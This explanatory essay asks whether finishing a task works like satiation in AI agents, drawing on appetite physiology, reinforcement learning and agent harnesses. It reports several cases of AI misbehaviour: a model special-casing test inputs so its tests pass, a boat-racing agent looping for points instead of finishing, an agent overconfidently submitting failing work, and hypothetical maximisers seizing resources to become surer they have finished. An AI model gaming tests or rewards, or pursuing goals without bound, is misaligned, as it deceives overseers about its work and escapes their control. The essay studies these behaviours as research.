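# Does Finishing a Task Work Like Satiation in AI Systems?

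## What are satiation, an episode and task completion?

Satiation is the process by which getting what one is driven to seek weakens the drive and ends the pursuit. In the standard example, a hungry animal eats, eating weakens its drive to eat, and it stops. Developers mostly train large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, through a process with a similar structure. A model gets a task and works on it, and the attempt ends when the work is done or a limit is reached. Nothing that happens afterwards counts toward the score for that attempt. Finishing a task may therefore be the closest thing these systems have to satiation. Whether the similarity extends beyond this structure matters to anyone who wants an AI system to do what it was asked to do and then stop.

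The comparison draws on the physiology of appetite and on reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from reward.

### A meal from start to finish

A few hours after a meal, the stomach has emptied and shrunk, so stretch receptors on the vagus nerve, which links gut and brain, are no longer stimulated. Falling nutrient levels also trigger the release of the hormone ghrelin. The brain combines the fast neural signal with the slower chemical one to produce hunger, according to the review *Deciphering obesity*. Rats, guinea pigs and people eat in separate bouts. *Bang-Bang Control of Feeding* reports that when food is freely available, the probability of eating rises as time passes and then drops once eating has begun.

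Eating is also rewarding, and the reward depends on how much the animal needs food. In *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, Keramati and Gutkin define the reward of an outcome as the amount by which it reduces the body's distance from its ideal state, so the same mouthful is more rewarding to a hungry animal than to a full one.

*Satiation and Stress-Induced Hypophagia* (Maniscalco, Kreisler and Rinaman, 2013) defines satiation as the natural process that ends a meal, in which an animal stops eating because of what it has already eaten during that meal. This process requires little of the brain, since rats still stop eating after surgeons disconnect the brainstem from the rest of the brain.

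In *Sequential appetite suppression by oral and visceral feedback to the brainstem*, Ly, Oh and colleagues (2023) recorded from neurons in the caudal brainstem of awake mice. When they pumped liquid food straight into the stomach, activity in one type of neuron (PRLH neurons) rose over many minutes. When the mice drank the same food, these neurons responded within seconds, in time with the licking, and quietened soon after it stopped. When the researchers used light to switch these neurons on whenever a mouse licked, the average bout of licking fell from 111 licks to 23, but the number of bouts did not change. A different type, GCG neurons, responded to mechanical signals from the gut, tracked how much the mouse had eaten and reduced appetite for tens of minutes. So the pace of a meal and its total size have at least partly separate controls. In *Cellular coding of ingestion in the caudal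 brainstem*, Ly, Yi and colleagues (2026) imaged single cells and found that, during ordinary eating, most neurons in the region respond mainly to quick signals from the mouth and throat rather than to slow feedback from the gut.

Satiation can occur before the body has replenished what it lacks. Thirst shows this more clearly than hunger. *The Neurocircuitry of fluid satiation* notes that drinking quenches thirst tens of minutes before the water reaches the circulation. The animal stops drinking on early evidence that relief is coming.

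Physiologists distinguish satiation from satiety, though everyday speech treats them as the same thing. Satiation ends a meal and so determines its size, while satiety is the state afterwards that delays the next meal and so determines how often the animal eats. An animal that finished every meal promptly but began another two minutes later would have satiation and almost no satiety. *Hunger and Satiety Mechanisms and Their Potential Exploitation* describes the usual cycle, in which satiety fades as the body finishes processing a meal, and hunger starts the next one. People can override both hunger and satiation, for example by putting off lunch until their lunch break or eating dessert when they are full.

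### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning divides the world into an agent, which acts, and an environment, which is everything else. At each time step, the agent receives a description of its situation, called the state, and chooses an action. One step later, it receives a number, called the reward, and enters a new state. For a program learning to run a maze, the state might be the square it occupies and the actions the four directions, with a reward of 1 for reaching the exit and 0 for everything else. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each state, and training adjusts the policy to increase the reward.

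More reward over time, that is. What the agent learns to maximise is the return, the sum of the rewards still to come:

G<sub>t</sub> = R<sub>t+1</sub> + γR<sub>t+2</sub> + γ²R<sub>t+3</sub> + …

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks rewards more the longer they take to arrive. If γ is 0.9 and the exit is three steps away, the exit's reward of 1 is worth 0.81 now, so a short route is worth more than a long one. If γ is 0, only the next reward matters, and textbooks call the agent myopic. The value of a state is the return the agent can expect from that state onward.

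Many tasks divide into episodes. An episode is a stretch of training or use, from a starting state to an end, within which reward counts. Then everything resets and the next episode begins. A state that ends an episode is called a terminal state. Theorists model it as a state that leads only back to itself and gives no further reward. Its value is therefore zero, and adding up rewards to the end of the episode gives the same total as adding them up forever.

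A game of chess is an episodic task, while running a chemical plant is a continuing task because it has no natural end. In a continuing task, a discount factor below 1 keeps the endless sum of rewards finite. Some problems fit either description. Balancing a pole on a moving cart can be treated as a series of attempts that each end when the pole falls, or as one unending task in which each fall brings a penalty.

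The paper *Gymnasium* (2024), which describes a standard software toolkit for reinforcement learning, calls the end of an episode a termination if it depends on the state the agent has reached, and a truncation if it depends on time. Reaching the maze's exit is a termination, and so is falling into a pit, because failure can also end a task. The distinction affects how the agent should act. If a car race terminates after a set number of laps, the agent should drive to do well over exactly that many laps, but if the episode is only truncated at that point, the agent should drive as though the race continued.

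A learning algorithm that ignores this difference learns the wrong thing. A common method estimates the value of a state as the next reward plus the discounted value of the state that follows. The second part must be set to zero at a terminal state but kept at a time limit imposed only for convenience, because there the agent could have gone on earning reward. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) shows how the handling of time limits affects what an agent learns, beginning with a toy problem. In an episode of ten steps, an agent can stay where it is for no reward, or jump to a second place for a reward of 1 and then receive -1 on every remaining step. Jumping on the tenth step earns 1, while jumping on the eighth gives a total of -1. An agent that can see how much time is left learns to wait and jump on the last step, while one that can't see this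 does best by never jumping.

They found the same thing in a simulated one-legged robot trained to hop forward. When the time limit was part of the task and the robot received the remaining time as an input, it learned to throw itself forward as time ran out. This gained it a little distance, and the fall that followed no longer lost it any future reward. When the limit was treated as an interruption instead, a robot trained on 200-step episodes learned to keep hopping for at least a million steps.

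### How a language-model agent works

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, choosing each based on all the text so far. A special end token closes the message. The model can only write text, so to make an agent, developers wrap it in a harness, which is software that gives the model tools, runs it in a loop and decides whether to call it again. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the harness around OpenAI's coding agent. The harness sends the model the user's request and a list of tools. The model replies with either a message for the user or a tool call, such as a request to run a command. If the reply is a tool call, the harness carries it out, adds the output to the text and queries the model again. The loop ends when a reply contains no tool call. GitHub's *The agent loop*, which documents a similar product, describes the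 harness as "purely mechanical" and the model as deciding when to stop. The stop decision is the model's act of stopping, whether by producing an end token, giving a final answer or not making another tool call.

This loop is easy to describe in reinforcement learning terms. In *SPROUT* (2026), a method for training coding agents, the state is the condition of the computer and whatever text the harness has kept, an action is everything the model does in one turn, and the model receives a single reward of 1 or 0 at the end. *SWE-Master* (2026) likewise gives a reward of 1 if the model's patch, its set of changes to the code, passes every test, and 0 otherwise. Episodes also have length limits. In *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model* (2026), a training episode can last up to 60 turns and 65,536 tokens of text, while an evaluation episode can last up to 150 turns and twice as many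 tokens. Training episodes are shorter mostly to reduce cost.

### One task, three endings

Anthropic's documentation for its agent software gives an example in which a user types "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts". In its first turn, the model runs the tests, and three fail. In the second, it reads the file and its tests. In the third, it edits the file and runs the tests again, and all three pass. In the fourth, it makes no tool call and writes a sentence reporting that it has fixed the bug. The harness then ends the loop and returns the message with a record of the cost.

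The model met the goal in the third turn, when it made the edit and the tests passed. It stopped in the fourth, and the episode ended when the harness then found no tool call to run. In training, the grader runs at this point. In *Training the Whole Agent*, for instance, it applies the patch to a fresh copy of the project and tests it there. The three endings are separate events, though in a job this simple they come so close together that they look like one. Passing the tests did not stop the harness, which would have run more edits if the model had requested them. The work ended only when the model replied without a tool call.

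On harder tasks, a model may stop, or its episode may end, before the task is complete. *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark of very long software tasks, includes a run in which the agent was near the end of its budget and submitted its work as final with 778 of 780 visible tests passing. The scoring was all-or-nothing, so it got zero. Another agent ran its own checks, counted 34,212 passes and no failures, and submitted with full confidence, but its work failed the stricter official tests. In a third run, the model was still working when a three-hour limit cut it off, with several parts of the program barely begun.

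Agents can also make the opposite mistake and keep working after the goal is met. *SWE-Master* attributes many failures to submit to underconfidence, where the agent checks its work repeatedly or writes tests so strict that its own patch cannot pass them. *Done, But Still Working* (2026) compares agents that run to their natural end with simple rules that would have submitted the work earlier, for example the first time the agent's own tests passed. It uses hidden tests, which the agent never sees, to check whether the patch worked at that point. Hidden tests are needed because an agent's own passing test is sometimes bad evidence that the goal is met, as the run with 34,212 passes shows.

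A harness can also restart the model after it stops. GitHub's software has one signal for when the loop has ended and another for when the model considers the task complete. In its autonomous mode, if the model stops without sending the completion signal, the harness inserts a message saying the task is not done and restarts the loop. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* (2026) describes a similar command. Each time the model tries to stop, a separate model checks whether the user's stated goal has been met and, if not, sends the first model back to work, up to a set number of turns. The model may also stop to ask the user a question rather than to end the task.

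Training can make the reward depend on whether the model decides to stop. *SWE-Master* gives the full reward to a patch that passes all the tests only if the model submitted it voluntarily. If the attempt reached a limit first, the system submits whatever the model has so far and multiplies any reward by a penalty factor. This gives the model an incentive to learn to stop, but the incentive alone doesn't determine which cues it learns to stop on.

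Standard reinforcement learning offers little help in defining satiation because it doesn't represent it. In *Where does value come from?*, Juechems and Summerfield make this criticism of its use as a theory of animal behavior. In the laboratory, a monkey works for sips of liquid until it is no longer thirsty enough to bother. The researcher then typically ends the session, treating the decline in thirst as a nuisance and leaving it out of the model. Juechems and Summerfield also point out that people will work tirelessly at a puzzle or a race for no apparent reward beyond the satisfaction of completing it, so for people, at least, finishing a task can be somewhat like eating a meal.

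The model that fixed auth.ts might have stopped because it registered that the tests passed and that this was what the user wanted. That would be goal-sensitive stopping. Or it might have stopped because such jobs usually end with a test run and a short summary. That would be cue-driven stopping, and the model would have stopped in the same place even if the tests had been worthless. The two look identical from outside on this one task. Does training on such episodes give a model something that works like satiation, or only a habit of stopping where its training examples stopped?

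## How closely does finishing a task resemble being sated?

An animal can stop eating because it is full or because its owner has taken away the bowl, but it is sated only in the first case. The table compares five features of satiation with what happens when a language model finishes a task.

| Feature of satiation | An animal that has eaten | A model that has finished a task | Does completion have the feature? |
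|---|---|---|---|
| An internal variable tracks the need | Stomach stretch, nutrients and hormones change with eating | The text records the work done, and some internal activity changes when tests pass | Might have |
| The thing sought loses value | The next mouthful is less rewarding | More work on this task earns nothing, but the next identical task pays in full | Might have within a task, lacks across tasks |
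| The decline is graded | The urge to eat weakens over the meal | Reward usually comes all at once, at the end | Mostly lacks |
| The need recovers over time | Hunger returns as the body uses up the meal | Nothing changes until a new request arrives | Lacks |
| Other drives take over | A fed but thirsty animal turns to water | The model turns to another task only if someone has supplied one | Might have, when one request contains several tasks |

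### What changes inside a model

An animal's needs are states of its body, but a language model has nowhere comparable to keep a need. Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, trace a model's reply to its weights (the numbers set by training), its context (the text in front of it) and some randomness in the choice of words. The weights normally stay the same during a task, so if anything inside the model tracks how much work remains, it has to come from the text.

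Researchers at Anthropic have found internal activity that looks a little like a drive. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions, and extracted the pattern of internal activity that went with each emotion. Anthropic's summary of the research, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), describes how the "desperate" pattern changed when the model had to write a function that summed a list of numbers impossibly fast. The pattern was weak during the first attempt, grew after each failure and spiked when the model considered cheating. The model then found a shortcut that worked only on the numbers in the tests, and the pattern subsided once the tests passed.

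The pattern built up while the model was failing and dropped when its tests passed, even though the function still didn't work in general. That alone doesn't spoil the comparison with satiation, because thirst also stops before the body has rehydrated. A bigger gap is that when the researchers artificially strengthened the pattern, they measured cheating, which increased, but not whether the model would keep working after its tests had passed.

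A model might also shift from tension to relief without needing anything, because it was trained on stories about people who fail repeatedly and then succeed. Schulz and Scheuber tested this kind of explanation on a report that GPT-4 became anxious after reading about traumatic events. They asked three models from other developers how a person who had read the same texts would score on an anxiety questionnaire. The predictions matched both the published rise in scores after the traumatic texts and the fall after a relaxation exercise, so it is impossible to tell from GPT-4's scores whether it was anxious or was predicting how an anxious person would answer.

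The artificial strengthening shows that the "desperate" pattern affects what the model does, but Sofroniew and colleagues found no evidence of an emotional state held in persistent neural activity. The patterns follow whichever emotion matters to the current passage, including a fictional character's, although the model can keep track of a state by looking back over earlier text. The researchers also expect models to have learned the concept of hunger from human writing. A model can have that concept, and write convincingly about a full stomach, without having a need that food or finished work would reduce.

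The fall in value is harder to find. Juechems and Summerfield contrast the points that a game-playing agent receives, which "evaporate" at once, with food, which the body stores. The stored food makes the next mouthful worth less. A language model that earns a reward of 1 for a patch stores nothing, and an identical patch in the next episode earns another 1. The value of continuing does drop to zero when an episode reaches a terminal state, but only because there is no more reward to collect. A sated animal doesn't want more food even when it is available.

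Finishing a task mostly lacks the graded decline of satiation because developers tend to score tasks as done or not done. Software agents that predate language models had the same limitation. In *Quantifying the progress of goals in intelligent agents*, Harland, Thangarajah and Yorke-Smith (2022) observe that such agents usually treat a goal as either complete or incomplete, and propose ways to calculate how complete it is, so that an agent could, for example, favour the goal nearest completion. A language model may well represent its progress too, but it usually lacks a reward that shrinks gradually as the task nears completion.

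Finishing a task has no equivalent of recovery, the return of hunger some time after a meal. A model that has just repaired one file will repair another if it gets the same request again. It resembles an animal with satiation, which ends a meal, but almost no satiety, which delays the next one. However, the model resumes work because someone sent it a new request, not because it became hungry again.

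Juechems and Summerfield apply the idea of distance from an ideal state to several needs at once. Once a thirsty animal has eaten, food brings it little closer to that state and water brings it much closer, so it goes to drink. A model asked to fix a bug and then update the documentation similarly moves from one job to the next. However, the user assigned both jobs, and when they are done the model has no other need to turn to.

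### Does the rat still want the food?

Anthony Dickinson, Bernard Balleine and other psychologists used a procedure called outcome devaluation to find out whether an animal acts to get a particular outcome or because its surroundings trigger a response. *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* (Bouton, 2021) describes the procedure. A rat learns to press a lever for food pellets. The experimenter then makes the pellets less attractive, either by letting the rat eat its fill or by pairing them with a drug that makes it sick. The rat can then press the lever again, but pressing no longer produces anything.

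The test must withhold the pellets, because otherwise the rat could learn during it that pressing now brings something it dislikes. Without them, the rat can hold back only by combining two things it already knows, that pressing produces this pellet and that it doesn't want this pellet now. Psychologists call the behavior goal-directed if the rat presses less, because it is then acting for the outcome, and habitual if it presses as much as before, even though it would refuse the pellet if offered it.

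*Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* (2026) reports a version of the test that uses satiety. Mice pressed a lever for one flavour of a nutritional drink. Before one test they had 45 minutes to fill up on that flavour, and before another they filled up on a flavour they had never worked for. Mice with limited training pressed less after filling up on the flavour they had earned. They drank similar amounts both times, so general fullness cannot explain the difference.

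*Predictive representations* (2024) explains this in terms of reinforcement learning. Goal-directed behavior corresponds to a learner that stores which outcome each action leads to and can check that outcome's current value. Habit corresponds to a learner that stores only how much reward each action has brought in the past. Eating changes the food's value but not that stored record, so the habitual rat has to learn anew that pressing is now pointless. Moderate training and complex tasks tend to leave animals goal-directed, while extensive training tends to make them habitual.

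Satiety can remove most of an animal's appetite without stopping it from responding to food cues. In *Sensory-Specific Satiety Dissociates General and Specific Pavlovian-Instrumental Transfer*, rats that had filled up on two foods pressed levers far less overall. Signals associated with each food still pushed them toward the lever that had earned it, though more weakly than before.

Whether a habit forms depends on how reliably the reward comes, as well as on the amount of training. Bouton trained rats to press during a 30-second tone that brought a pellet only about half the time. After 66 sessions and roughly 1,054 rewarded presses, they were still goal-directed. Rats pressing freely in long sessions can form a habit after about 360. When every tone brought a pellet, the rats formed a habit. Bouton suggests that animals stop paying attention to what they are doing once the reward becomes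 predictable.

One procedure closely resembles the episodes used to train AI models. A lever slides into the cage, the fifth press delivers a pellet, and the lever slides out again, so the rat never has to decide that it has finished. Bouton's rats formed habits under this procedure after extended training, even when only half the trials ended with a pellet. *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation* reports that rats working for sugar in this way ignored devaluation, while rats working for the same sugar on a free-running schedule did not.

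The researchers attribute the effect to how noticeable the lever's arrival is. Their experiments do not separate its arrival from its removal, so they do not establish that endings imposed from outside cause habits. The results also depended on how the researchers devalued the food. After eight weeks of training, rats working for grain pellets still pressed less when they were full, but they kept pressing after the pellets had been paired with sickness. A language model may not form habits under the same conditions as a rat.

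### The same test for a model

The simplest equivalent for a model is to give it a goal that has already been met and see whether it still acts. Suppose a user asks a model to fix the failing tests in auth.ts, but the tests pass when the model runs them. The model should report this and stop if its work depends on the goal, but it will probably edit the file anyway if it is responding to the form of the request. Researchers have tested models this way on code that someone had already fixed.

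Finishing a task differs from devaluation in that a sated rat can still get its pellet, while a model that has fixed the bug has nothing left to achieve. To match devaluation more closely, an experimenter could leave the bug in place and tell the model that the user no longer wants it fixed. A model might handle one of these situations well and the other badly, so it makes sense to test both.

Schulz and Scheuber have designed, but not run, a more literal version for studying compulsive behavior. An agent would learn by trial and error which responses earn rewards. One copy would be trained briefly and an identical copy at length. The researchers would then make an outcome worthless, either by silently setting its reward to zero in a separate phase or by telling the agent, and test the agent without feedback. Because an agent can solve such simple tasks in many ways, they would also look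 inside the network for a pathway leading straight from cue to response, and silence it if they found one. If excess habit were the problem, the agent should then respond to the outcome's new value.

If a model keeps editing code that already works, its behavior alone may not show whether it has a habit or has misread the test output. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) raises this problem for behavioral tests in general, since consistent failure can reflect a lack of ability. The study therefore combines behavioral tests in altered grid environments with probes that look for information about the goal in the agent's internal activity.

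Experiments on people have had a related difficulty. In an influential study, volunteers learned to press keys for two snacks, then ate one of them until it was unappealing. Those trained for one day then pressed less for that snack, but those trained for three days did not, which looked like a habit forming. Three later studies failed to replicate the effect of training. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, suspected that many of the people who kept pressing still wanted the food. They might have planned to eat it later, thought that more rewards meant a better performance, or pressed out of boredom. The researchers replaced the snacks with money and made one outcome cause a loss. Among 107 students, longer training still had no effect, and most behaved in a goal-directed way. Habit-like pressing was more common among those for whom the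 devaluation had been less effective.

A model may likewise edit working code for another reason, such as an instruction elsewhere in its prompt to keep the code tidy. The experimenter has to make sure no useful work remains before attributing the edits to habit.

A model's stopping can also be misleading evidence. If the user writes "this is already fixed", the model may stop because conversations containing such a sentence tend to end soon afterwards. Stopping is better evidence if the model has run the tests itself and found that they pass, and better still if the finished state looks unlike the endings in its training.

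### Fulfilling an intention

Finishing a task may be more like carrying out an intention than satisfying hunger. Someone who means to post a letter stops intending to once they have posted it, but they don't become sated as they would after eating.

In *Accessibility from active and fulfilled goals* (2005), Jens Förster, Nira Liberman and Tory Higgins tested whether finishing a task changes how readily related ideas come to mind. They asked people to look through a series of pictures for a picture of glasses followed by a picture of scissors, and timed how quickly they recognised words related to glasses. People who were still searching recognised these words faster than people without that goal. After they had found the pair, they became slower than the comparison group. Both effects were larger when people had a stronger motive to find the pair. These results should be treated with some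 caution, because a journal later retracted a different paper by Förster after Dutch investigators concluded that someone had manipulated its data. Förster denied doing so.

If the finding holds, reaching a goal not only ends the behavior but also makes the goal fade from mind, even when no bodily need is involved. A user's request, however, stays in a model's context after the work is done, and the model has to infer from the text that follows that the request no longer calls for action. Researchers could look for an equivalent of the fading with probes like those used in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. That study compares an agent's activity before and after it reasons, so they would need to compare it before and after the agent finishes the task instead.

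Philosophers and computer scientists have defined this sort of commitment precisely. Cohen and Levesque, in *Intention is choice with commitment* (1990), set out to specify when an agent may drop a goal. Their central notion is the persistent goal, which Creel, Menzel and Ioerger, in *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation* (2007), write in roughly this form for an agent x and a condition p:

P-GOAL(x, p) ≡ CHOOSE(x, LATER p) ∧ BEL(x, ¬p) ∧ BEFORE(BEL(x, p) ∨ BEL(x, □¬p), ¬CHOOSE(x, LATER p))

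In words, the agent has chosen that p will come true later and believes that p is not true now. It will not abandon that choice until it believes either that p is true or that p never will be. (The square means "always".)

What matters here is whether the agent believes that p is true. The coding agent that wrongly took its 34,212 passes as proof of success would therefore have been entitled to drop its goal. It doesn't matter who brought p about, so the agent can stop if a colleague fixes the bug first. An agent may also give up on a goal it believes to be impossible. Hunger is different, because an animal in an empty cage stays hungry even after it learns that there is no food.

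An assistant should also stop when its goal is still possible but nobody wants it any more. In *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* (1991), Rao and Georgeff call an agent "fanatically committed" if it keeps a goal until it believes the goal is achieved or unachievable. Such an agent would keep repairing auth.ts after the user had cancelled the request. A useful assistant needs the relativized commitment that Cohen and Levesque also allow for, which an agent may drop when the condition it depends on, such as the user's wish, no longer holds.

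The definition also explains the missing recovery. Munindar Singh noticed that, under the original theory, an agent could not intend the same action twice in a row, because it would have to believe it had not just done that action. Creel and colleagues solve this by tying each action to its expected result. For example, a lumberjack's second chop is meant to cut deeper than the first. Similarly, a model that fixes one bug and then accepts an identical request for another file has taken on a different goal rather than become unsatisfied again.

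All of these are achievement goals, which an agent drops once it reaches the desired state. A maintenance goal is to keep something true indefinitely. Harland and colleagues give the example of a Mars rover. It drops the goal of performing an experiment once the experiment is done, but it must always keep enough battery charge to get back to base. The rover acts when the charge runs low and goes back to monitoring once the charge is restored.

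Hunger serves a maintenance goal, because the body has to keep its energy supply within limits for life and each meal helps only temporarily. "Fix the failing tests" is an achievement goal, and once the tests pass there is nothing left to maintain. "Keep the tests passing" would be a maintenance goal, which a model that does its work once and ends its turn cannot meet unless something restarts it. Finishing a task therefore resembles the end of one meal much more than the cycle of hunger and satiety.

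### Does it matter who ends the task?

There is a good case for the modest claim that completing a task is the closest thing a language model has to satiation. When a model runs the tests, the tests pass and it makes no further tool calls, it stops because it has reached its goal. Models also stop when they hit a token limit, refuse a request or need to ask the user something, but reaching the goal isn't what stops them in those cases. The similarity extends to mistakes, since animals and models can both stop too soon in response to early signs of success.

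The argument against the resemblance is that developers impose the ending from outside. They choose the task, decide what counts as success and cut off the reward. The harness ends the episode, and the next one starts from scratch. An animal that eats until the experimenter removes the bowl has not shown that it can be sated, and neither has a model that works until its episode ends.

This objection is right about time limits and terminal states. It is weaker against the stop decision, which the model makes while the harness would still run another command. That decision can resemble satiation even if training instilled it, since evolution instilled satiation in animals and nobody thinks a rat's fullness is fake for that reason. The resemblance depends on what the model bases its decision on now. A sated rat leaves food in the bowl. A comparable model would stop because the job was done,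 even though it had the tools, budget and permission to continue. It would also stop if someone else had finished the job, or if the job had been finished in a way the model had never seen in training.

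## Does an agent that maximises reward have a reason to stop?

An ideal reward maximiser always takes the course with the highest expected return. Unlike a sated rat, which has lost interest in food, it cannot lose interest in reward. It stops when stopping has a higher expected return than carrying on. Real models may not behave like this, but the ideal case shows which behaviour a given reward favours.

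### What a terminal state is worth

A terminal state is worth zero only because no reward can be earned after it, not because the agent is sated. Zero can still be better or worse than the value of continuing, so the agent does better to end the episode if continuing would lose points, and to keep going if it would gain them.

Suppose finishing a task ends the episode and earns an agent a bonus of 10, and the agent can finish at step 5 or at step 100. Which is better depends on what other rewards it would gain or lose by continuing.

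| Reward apart from the bonus | Return for finishing at step 5 | Return for finishing at step 100 | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cost of 1 per step | 5 | -90 | Finish early |
| A gain of 1 per step | 15 | 110 | Finish late |
| None | 10 | 10 | No difference |
| None, but the bonus shrinks by 1% with each step | About 9.5 | About 3.7 | Finish early |

The task, the bonus and the terminal state are the same in every row, so a bonus for finishing doesn't by itself give an agent a reason to finish soon.

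When the bonus for finishing is the only reward and delay doesn't shrink it, the agent has no reason to hurry. A robot that earns 1 for escaping a maze, and nothing otherwise, loses no reward by wandering, provided it gets out eventually. Designers often deduct a point per step to prevent this. A coding agent that earns 1 for a working patch and 0 for anything else also has no reason to hurry, at least until it nears a limit on the length of its attempt.

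An agent that gains reward on every step may do best never to finish. The less it discounts future reward, the larger the bonus needed to make finishing worthwhile. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward of 1 on every step forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.99), or 100, so the bonus has to exceed 100. With a discount factor of 0.9, the same rewards are worth only 10, so any bonus above 10 is enough.

### Agents that avoid the finish

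OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat racing video game. The researchers assumed that a high score would mean finishing the race, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and none directly for progress. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and hit the same three targets over and over, timing each lap to reach them just after they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but it still scored 20% more than human players on average, and more than it could have earned by completing the course normally.

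The thousandth target was worth as much to the agent steering the boat as the first. An animal would have tired of the targets, as it tires of a food it keeps eating. Under a homeostatic reward, each new target would have been worth less as the agent's need fell.

One remedy OpenAI suggested was to have agents learn from human demonstrations, since most people playing the game would try to finish the race. But imitation can cause the same problem. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) examines a family of imitation methods in which a second network, the discriminator, learns to tell an expert's actions from the agent's. The agent earns reward for actions that look like the expert's. If D is the discriminator's estimated probability that an action came from the expert, a common formula for the reward is −log(1 − D). This is never negative, so the agent earns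 some reward on almost every step, but it earns nothing once the episode ends.

Kostrikov and colleagues illustrate the result with a three-state task. The expert goes from the first state to the second, and then to the goal. An agent could instead go to the second state, go back to the first, and then follow the expert's route. The step back earns almost nothing, because the expert never takes it, but the detour lets the agent collect the reward for the first move twice. They put that reward at about 0.3 and the reward for the final move at about 0.477. With a discount factor of 0.99, the expert's route yields about 0.77 and the detour about 1.06. The expert's route would yield more only if the reward for the first move were less than about 0.01.

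Another common reward formula, log(D), is never positive. Each step lowers the agent's total reward, so the agent does better by ending the episode quickly, even when the expert would have kept going. A formula that allows both positive and negative rewards can lead to a similar problem. Early in training, the discriminator easily tells the agent from the expert, so most of the rewards are negative, and agents often learn to end the episode instead of imitating the expert.

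The experiments show how much the sign of the reward can matter. In one, the researchers trained a simulated hopping robot using the positive formula and an untrained discriminator that gave 0.5 for everything. The robot had no demonstrations to learn from, and its reward carried no information about hopping. It still reached about a third of the expert's score, because staying upright prolonged the episode and earned it more reward. In another, a simulated robot arm had to reach a block as quickly as possible or push one block up against another. With the same formula, the arm completely failed to learn from 600 human demonstrations.

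The researchers stopped assuming that a terminal state earns zero. They gave the discriminator data showing that the expert's episodes ended there, and the agent learned a reward for having ended, just as it did for any other situation. In effect, this made finishing attractive, and the arm then learned its tasks quickly. *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (2021) notes that this approach turns a finite task into an endless one and requires extra terminal states in the environment.

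*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) proves a more general result about an idealised agent that knows exactly how its environment works. The paper treats the agent's death as, in effect, a terminal state. If no reward is negative and the agent still has something to gain, it avoids any action that leads to certain death. If all rewards are negative, it takes such an action whenever one is available. The proof works by comparing future reward with zero, as in the table.

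In a task that never ends, subtracting 1 from every reward lowers the return of every course of action equally, so their ranking stays the same. If the task can end, the reward after it ends stays at zero, so the same subtraction makes ending more attractive relative to continuing. When rewards run from 0 to 1, ending is the worst possible outcome, but shifting them to run from -1 to 0 makes it the best.

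Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest using this as a safety device. An agent with negative rewards would shut itself down once it was capable enough to do so, instead of continuing to increase its own intelligence. They acknowledge that such an agent would itself be dangerous, and that real agents may not behave like their idealised one. It would also be a poor example of satiation, since it would stop to avoid further negative reward, whether or not it had accomplished anything.

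### When time runs out

A time limit can make a reward-maximising agent stop without succeeding. Pardo and colleagues built a small grid with goals in opposite corners that give rewards of 50 and 20. Each move subtracts 1 from the agent's reward, standing still subtracts nothing, and the episode ends after three steps. An agent that is given the time remaining goes for a goal if it can reach one in time, and otherwise stays where it is. An observer might mistake the stationary agent for a contented one, though it hasn't reached a goal. An agent that isn't given the time remaining heads for the nearest goal even when it can't get there in time, and loses reward with each move.

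A deadline can also encourage recklessness. In another of their tasks, a car is stuck behind a slow queue and earns a reward of 1 only if it reaches an exit before time runs out. It can wait, with a 50% chance of moving up a place, or overtake, with an 80% chance of moving up and a 10% chance of a crash that ends the episode. A crash and a timeout both earn zero, so the agent has nothing to lose by overtaking when there is too little time to reach the exit by waiting.

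The same researchers trained an agent to balance a pole for a limited time. Its estimate of the reward still to come fell steadily as the limit approached, because it had fewer moments of balancing left. This looks something like appetite fading over a meal, but each additional moment of balancing was worth as much as before.

### Can a maximiser ever be sure it has finished?

In a maze, reaching the exit ends the episode whatever the agent believes. Many goals have no such endpoint, so the agent has to judge for itself whether it has succeeded. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues in his book *Superintelligence* (2014) that this could keep a maximiser working indefinitely, even on a small job. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading group's summary of the relevant chapter, gives the example of an agent whose only goal is to make ten paperclips. Once it seems to have made them, it always gains more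 by becoming surer that there are ten than by doing nothing. Its senses or memory might be wrong, so it can never be certain, and it may go on gathering resources to reduce its doubt.

In *AI Alignment*, the transcript of a 2016 talk, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that capping an agent's score doesn't necessarily give it a reason to stop. His example comes from Disney's *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the workshop. Yudkowsky gives the broom a utility function, a score for each outcome, of 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it is empty. The broom can't be certain of the results of its actions, so it maximises the expected score, which here equals the probability that the cauldron is full. Another bucket can always raise that probability slightly, so the score doesn't imply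 "a finite amount of effort, and then being satisfied".

Yudkowsky tightens the job in Arbital's *Task (AI goal)*. The broom now has to finish by 1 pm, and the cauldron counts as full once it is 90% full. There can still be an endless series of plans, π<sub>1</sub>, π<sub>2</sub>, π<sub>3</sub> and so on, each taking more effort than the one before and each slightly better by the broom's standard:

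E[U | π<sub>1</sub>] < E[U | π<sub>2</sub>] < E[U | π<sub>3</sub>] < …

The deadline limits how long the broom can usefully pour, but not how hard it tries before then. After 1 pm, nothing the broom does can affect its score, because it can no longer change whether the cauldron was full in time. It therefore has no reason to keep pouring, but no reason to stand still either.

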